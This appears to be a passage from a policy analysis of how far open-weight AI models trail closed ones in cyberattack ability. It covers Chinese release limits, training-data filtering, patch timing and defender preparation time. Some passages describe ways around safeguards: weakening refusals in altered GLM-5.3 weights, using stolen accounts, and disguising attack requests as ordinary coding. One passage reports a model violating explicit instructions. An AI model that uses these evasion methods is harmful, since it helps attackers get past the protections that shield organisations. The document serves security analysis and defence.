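Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry beforehand, including when they license model weights for use abroad. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases.

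The draft also gives developers a reason to publish soon, because the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Beijing hasn't turned against open models in general. In July, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source, although The Wire China (2026) reports that he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech.

### What the developers changed

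Alibaba's decision to release Qwen4-Max only as a hosted service, on 16 November, is the easiest to verify. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) quotes the company as promising smaller open-weight models from the series "soon", without naming them or giving dates. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, so publishing its weights would require a licence under the draft.

It is much less clear that the draft, or concern about hacking, made Alibaba withhold them. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* links the model's upgraded security measures to recent incidents and similar moves by Tencent and Moonshot. But Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, more than a year before the draft. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), the company's later flagships up to April 2026 also stayed closed, and it had a commercial reason.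 It wants $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, and it can charge for access to a model that customers can't download.

The evidence on Tencent and Moonshot comes mostly from the press. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced cyber functions in Hy4 before releasing it in early November and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They don't quote either company on what it removed or how, but they do quote Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, on a possible reason for limiting a model. He said that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level where real harm is possible.

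Government pressure may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Z.ai had already delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights in August for security checks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Ding and Anderson do not list DeepSeek among the companies limiting their models.

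As of early December, no one appears to have published an independent test of the reduced models' cyber ability. A useful test would run Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench with the same tools and budget. Testers could then train the newer model briefly on security material and test it again. If it quickly reached Kimi K3's level, Moonshot probably suppressed the skill rather than removing it.

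### Filtering the training data

A developer can make a model less useful for hacking in several ways. The simplest is to train it to refuse, but the ability remains for anyone who gets past the refusals. The developer can also train the model further to make it worse at attacks, or remove material about cyberattacks from the data before training.

In the third approach, a program scores each document in the training data and discards those that look too dangerous. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect.

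Dangerous documents are hard to filter out because they are rare. Suppose a developer has 36 trillion tokens of training data, and 0.01% of it, or 3.6 billion tokens, is offensive hacking material. A filter that catches 95% of that material still leaves 180 million tokens. If the same filter wrongly discards 1% of everything else, the developer loses about 360 billion harmless tokens, a hundred times the original amount of hacking material.

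Those mistakes probably matter more in cyber than in biology. Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialised facts and laboratory methods that a model doesn't need for writing software or answering most questions. A hacker uses much the same knowledge as a programmer, including how programs manage memory, how to debug them and how networks check passwords. Even a security fix shows where the flaw was. A filter strict enough to remove all of this would make the model worse at programming, and coding is one of the main things these companies sell.

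Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have kept its coding ability. In Alibaba's launch figures, which TecAdmin reproduces, it scored 75.5 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 75.7 for Qwen4-Max. Moonshot may have removed the hacking material very precisely or removed little of it.

The timing also raises doubts about how deep the changes go. Pre-training a large model takes months, and Hy4 came out about three weeks after the draft rules, so if Tencent filtered its pre-training data, it must have decided to do so well before October. If the draft prompted the change, Tencent probably used a quicker method. Kimi K3.1 Pro's name suggests it shares a base model with Kimi K3, in which case Moonshot must have made its changes after pre-training.

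### Whether later training can restore the skill

Filtering the training data should be harder to undo than refusal training, because someone with the weights would have to teach the model the missing material instead of recovering knowledge it already has. But later training can add a lot of cyber ability to an unchanged base model, as GLM-5.3 shows.

This doesn't directly test whether a filtered model's abilities can be restored, because there is no sign that Z.ai had filtered the base model. Z.ai also has far more expertise and computing power than most criminal groups. Still, a model can practise exploits against an automatic checker, whereas in biology it would often need a laboratory experiment to check its answers.

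An attacker may not need to restore all the knowledge that filtering removed from a model's training data. The agent in Unit 42's case downloaded public exploit code when it needed some, and filtering can't remove what a model reads while it works. A model that understands programming well could use such code even if it had never seen any in training. Only one capable group has to do the retraining, because it can then share the altered weights with everyone else.

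Filtering still helps if it makes attacks slower, less reliable or more expensive. It would probably be most effective against people who can download a model but can't retrain it, and least effective against a well-funded group with its own specialists.

### What happens to the measured gap

If Chinese developers keep limiting their new models, the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models will probably widen. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 lags by about four months, and that figure will stay the same because it is based on fixed release dates. But GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at exploiting browser flaws. If nobody publishes a better model for this work, the best downloadable model in April 2027 will only roughly match a year-old closed model, while closed models continue to improve.

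The gap could widen without Chinese laboratories falling further behind, because they could keep stronger versions for their own use or for approved customers, as American companies do. Z.ai already planned to offer GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. Qwen4-Max also makes it more important to separate the comparison between Chinese and American models from the one between open and closed models, since the two used to be nearly the same.

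The limits do not affect models that are already public, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attackers chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models over stronger ones, so releasing a weaker Hy4 or keeping Qwen4-Max closed may make little difference to them for now.

Americans who want to restrict Chinese open-weight models can cite the security risk and a March report by a US congressional commission. According to Jordamøn, the commission warned that free models tie developers to Chinese cloud services. Opponents can reply that many American startups build on these models, that Hugging Face needed one to investigate a breach, and that a US ban wouldn't take the weights away from attackers abroad.

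## What the gap means for security analysis

In 2026, UK AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI and Lyptus Research, a group of AI safety researchers, each estimated how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. Lee and Barry (2026) present Epoch AI's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder reports Lyptus's estimate in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, had already given a rough figure in June.

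| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Published | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | models from January to September 2025 | July 2026 | internal tests | 6–10 |
| Lyptus Research | open-weight models as a group | 2026 | time horizon, 291 tasks | about 5.7 |
| Andrew Strait, UK AISI | open-weight models as a group | June 2026 | rough estimate | 5–7 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 70 narrow tasks | 5 |
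| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | The Last Ones | over 7 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | The Last Ones | just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | combined cyber scale | about 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | cyber assessment | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Cyber ECI | 6–7 |

Kimi K3 is missing because UK AISI and CAISI compared it with American models by score and gave no lag in months.

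Two figures are directly comparable if the same tester used the same test. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was a month closer to the frontier than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a small difference given how much the figures depend on release dates. CAISI's two figures are comparable if the agency kept the same scale. AISI's and CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 agree, although they come from different tests. Strait's estimate adds little because he presumably relied on his own institute's tests.

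CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ by two to three months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the Cyber ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. GLM-5.3 improved greatly at exploit building, so the longer lag can't be the result of the index ignoring this skill. The size of the April jump may explain more of the difference, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. A model that scores slightly below it may therefore match only closed models from much earlier.

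Lyptus, like METR, measures models by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can handle. It found that the horizon for cyber tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trail the frontier by the same 5.7 months, so on this measure they can handle tasks about half as long.

The token budget had a larger effect than that. Raising it from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, or about 1.8 doublings (log₂(10.5/3.1)). At Lyptus's rate, that increase would take ten months. If an open-weight model gained as much from a larger budget, an attacker could make up the whole lag by paying for five times as many tokens.

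### The argument for preparation time

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, a period in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before anyone can download a model that does the same. The argument needs five premises:

1. Closed models reach a dangerous capability first.
2. Defenders get access to those models and use it.
3. Open-weight models reach the same capability within months.
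4. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them.
5. Attackers are held back by their lack of access to capable models.

AISI concludes that defenders have a short time to prepare, and it repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence. Its conclusion rests on the unstated assumption that attackers are held back by a lack of access to capable models. If something else holds them back, the arrival of an open-weight model wouldn't change much.

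Closed models have led AISI's cyber tests since the institute began tracking them in 2023. They clearly lead in building exploits and carrying out long attacks, but not in finding flaws, where GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have matched American models in some tests. Where closed models have no lead, defenders get no time to prepare before open-weight models have the same skill.

The best tool may also come from outside both groups of developers. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the security firm Aisle claimed its system of agents beat Mythos in several tests. It also reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos.

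**Defenders use their access.** The main example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) says both the project and the model were announced on 7 April 2026. Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The figure comes from Anthropic, but *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) also noted a spike in published vulnerabilities after Mythos came out. The timing alone doesn't show how much of the spike was due to Mythos, because GPT-5.5 came out in the same month.

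Some defenders had a longer head start than others. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights in late August, about 143 days after the Glasswing announcement. According to Figueiredo, the list of financial firms with access to Mythos was still growing in early June. A bank that joined on 4 June had about 85 days before the weights came out. A company that never got access had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software it used.

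**Open-weight models follow within months.** This happened with browser exploits, which GLM-5.3 built nearly as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. Strait suggested it would take five to seven months, which, counted from Mythos Preview's announcement, meant between early September and early November. GLM-5.3's weights arrived slightly sooner.

Chinese open-weight models are taking longer to catch up in other skills. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the attack in only one of ten attempts; four publicly released closed models had already completed it. Chinese limits on releasing cyber-capable models could extend the time left to prepare.

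**Nobody can recall published weights.** This is the most certain of the five premises. Refusals also provide little lasting protection. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened them in an altered copy of GLM-5.3, which still performed most of its normal tasks. A downloaded model becomes less useful to attackers as developers fix the flaws it can exploit, but its users can also train it further.

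**Attackers need access to better models.** This is the weakest premise. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes a criminal economy of access brokers, payment services and markets for attack tools, and argues that no single task holds most of it back. If exploit building takes up a fraction f of an attacker's time and a model makes it k times faster, the whole operation becomes faster by a factor of

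1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If building exploits takes 10% of an operation's time, even a model that builds them instantly speeds up the operation by only 11%. A weaker model that makes every stage twice as fast would double the operation's speed.

Saxe expects the second kind of change to come from private models at GLM-5.2's level and above, with criminals supervising teams of agents through the stages of a break-in. If he is right, the time to prepare for much ordinary crime ran out in June or earlier, before any open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at exploits. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit his account better than AISI's, since the attackers mostly combined cheap DeepSeek models with stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

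Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that more than a month after Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Donweb's blog article *GLM-5.3*, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

His observation is good evidence against an immediate wave of severe attacks. But a month is a short time, and investigators may not learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from Vapor Panda's agents and still couldn't identify one of the two models the group used.

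### Five months to fix ten thousand flaws

A flaw found through Project Glasswing remains dangerous until someone confirms it, the maintainers write a fix and users install it. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws found, not fixed. Maintainers would have had to fix about 70 a day to finish before the GLM-5.3 weights came out.

In an invented example, a partner finds a flaw 60 days after the project begins, and the maintainers publish a fix 45 days later. Users then have 38 days to install it before the weights arrive on day 143. If the number of unprotected machines halves every h days, the share still exposed after t days is

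0.5^(t/h).

The table shows the result for three assumed patching speeds. The last column uses an assumed lag of 198 days (six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's range) before a matching open-weight model arrives.

| Unprotected machines halve every | Exposed if the weights arrive on day 143 | Exposed if they arrive on day 198 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7% | under 1% |
| 30 days | 42% | 12% |
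| 90 days | 75% | 49% |

The extra two months help most at the middle patching speed, where the exposed share falls by 30 percentage points. Organisations that patch quickly are mostly safe with or without the extra time, and about half of the slowest group remains exposed even with it.

Real patching times vary more than this. Many browsers update themselves within days, while the Greek government body that Vapor Panda attacked had probably left its keys unchanged for years. The difference between a four-month lag and a ten-month lag matters little for an organisation that slow.

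Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. Once such a fix is public, the risk depends on how soon users install it, and defenders can no longer count on the months it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed one.

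Every flaw that Glasswing participants report leads to a fix that someone with GLM-5.3 can study. Chmura predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws over the following months. Maintainers can reduce the risk by publishing each fix and its update at the same time, but they can't make everyone install the update.

This means defenders need to put as much effort into delivering fixes as into finding flaws. A second team searching for bugs adds little if the maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Glasswing still wasn't a mistake, because attackers could also have found unknown flaws in critical software with their own methods.

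### Dangerous abilities and relative lags

A lag measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones, but a company's exposure depends on whether any available model can break into its systems. Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the components of an exploit and combine those components into a complete attack. GLM-5.3 can now do this in some attempts. Although Mythos 5 does it more often, anyone whose browser GLM-5.3 can exploit is still at risk.

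Suppose open-weight models stay exactly six months behind closed ones. If a closed model can first break into a common type of company network in January, an open-weight model can do the same in July. Far more people can then attack such networks, even though the lag hasn't changed. If a much better closed model comes out in August, the lag grows, but the networks are no safer from the open-weight model.

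The level of ability that matters depends on the target. Kimi K3 can already attack some small, weakly defended networks, but it would probably fail against one as secure as Zero Energy.

Price also affects which targets are worth attacking. A Firefox exploit costs roughly $1,000, so an attacker could afford to use one against a bank but might not bother with a home user. A security analyst therefore needs to know what a model can do to a particular kind of system, how often it succeeds and what each success costs.

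The relative gap still helps analysts judge how much of an advantage defenders could have. A defender with a stronger model may find flaws that no attacker's model can find yet. But this only helps defenders who have access to the model and can act on the results.

### What an attacker can actually use

The American models' scores come from tests run without the filters that ordinary users face. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. An attacker who can't pass the vetting has to choose between a closed model with safeguards and an open-weight model without effective ones. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks in Irregular's long attack scenarios.

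Safeguards can make a closed model's practical advantage over an open-weight model much smaller than the measured one, or even reverse it. For example, if a closed model would succeed in 40% of attacks without safeguards, and its filters stop 70% of attempts at random, its success rate falls to 12%. An attacker would do equally well with an open-weight model that succeeds in 12% of attacks, and better with it if the filters stopped more than 70% of attempts.

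How much filters hinder an attacker depends on the attacker. In Anthropic's tests, simple ways of getting around safeguards failed against Claude models, which suggests that the filters stop many unskilled users. But the group that manipulated Claude Code in 2025 got a lot of help before Anthropic noticed. Some attackers use stolen accounts, and others may disguise their requests as ordinary programming. For a skilled and patient attacker, the practical gap is therefore probably closer to the measured one.

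Defenders without special access face the same choice, which is why Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2. Vetted users can get less restricted models, and according to Axios, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive in June. A small company that hasn't applied, or that OpenAI turns down, still gets the public version.

### Published weights and the Chinese state

The measured lag also doesn't show how far the Chinese state trails the United States in offensive cyber work. Chinese government hackers can download GLM-5.3, so its capabilities are the minimum available to them. They may also have unreleased models, versions with the functions that Z.ai reserves for verified users, or copies trained further on records of real intrusions. Experienced hackers can also take over where a model gets stuck.

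State groups do not necessarily use the best model available to them. The Chinese hackers who TeamT5 says preferred DeepSeek may have had access to better models and seen no need for them.

If Chinese companies keep their strongest cyber models private, public tests will become even less informative about the Chinese government's cyber capabilities, because the government might still have access to those models. American officials could be badly mistaken if they took a wider measured gap as a sign that China was falling behind.

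### Whether open weights help defenders more

Maintainers who find a flaw can fix it for everyone who installs the update, and attackers can use it only until someone fixes it. Maintainers can also run a model on every code change before release, and open weights let them do this without applying for access or sending private code to another company. If defenders use these models widely, the number of easily found flaws should gradually fall.

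Lawfare argues that governments can't keep such models from attackers anyway, calling the attempt "an unwinnable battle." It recommends that they put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems. It describes a hypothetical world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

GLM-5.3 is still too large to run on consumer graphics cards. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for those cards matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. If cyber ability followed the same pattern, a desktop computer could run a model like Mythos Preview by about April 2027. A year's delay would still be useful if defenders took advantage of it, so Lawfare's argument isn't enough to show that restrictions are pointless.

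The main objection to the case for open weights is that they may give attackers more new capability than they give defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require registration for the models most capable of exploitation. A legitimate organisation can apply for these restricted American models, but a criminal is much less likely to get approval.

Defenders also have to be more thorough. Suppose a program has N exploitable flaws, defenders find and fix each one with probability q, and an attacker finds each one with probability a. If all these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw with probability

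1 − (1 − a(1 − q))^N.

With 20 flaws and a = 30%, the attacker is almost certain to find one if defenders do nothing.

| Share of flaws that defenders fix | Attacker's chance of finding an unfixed one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 99% | 6% |

Fixing half of the flaws barely helps in this example. But if both sides use the same model, their results are no longer independent, because the model will tend to find the same flaws for both. A defender who runs it first and delivers the fixes in time removes most of what the attacker would have found, so defenders have a good reason to run each new open-weight model on their own code as soon as it comes out. Different models find different flaws, though, as Lebovic's test of DeepSeek and GLM showed, so no single model is enough.

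Defenders also need a model that follows restrictions, which matters less to attackers. After seeing GLM-5.3 violate explicit instructions, Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such models comply before giving them more access or autonomy.

Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers probably depends on the organisation. A well-run software project that can scan its code, fix it quickly and update its users automatically is likely to gain more than its attackers do. A hospital with old equipment that nobody can patch gains very little, while its attackers get a more capable tool. Nobody has measured which effect is larger across the economy. AISI recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access.

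### Tests without active defenders

All the lags in the table compare attackers with other attackers, not with defenders, who may also be improving. A company that starts using a strong model to monitor its network could become harder to attack even while open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

The Last Ones, AISI's range, can't measure how well a model avoids detection because it has no defenders. Suppose two models can both complete its 32 steps, but one has a 2% chance of alerting a defender at each step and the other has a 10% chance. The quieter model would complete the attack unnoticed in about 52% of attempts (0.98^32), and the noisier one in about 3% (0.9^32). Both would get the same score on the range and therefore the same lag.

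Agents as fast as Vapor Panda's may create more suspicious activity, but they also leave defenders less time to stop it. A company whose security staff work only during the day could lose its data overnight even if good detection software raised an alarm, because no one would be there to respond.

Irregular's scenarios include some monitoring, and Zero Energy has automatic protection, so both test models against some defences. Testers could go further by putting a security team on the network and recording how often each model reaches its goal before the team shuts it out. They could then repeat the test with an AI system helping the defenders.
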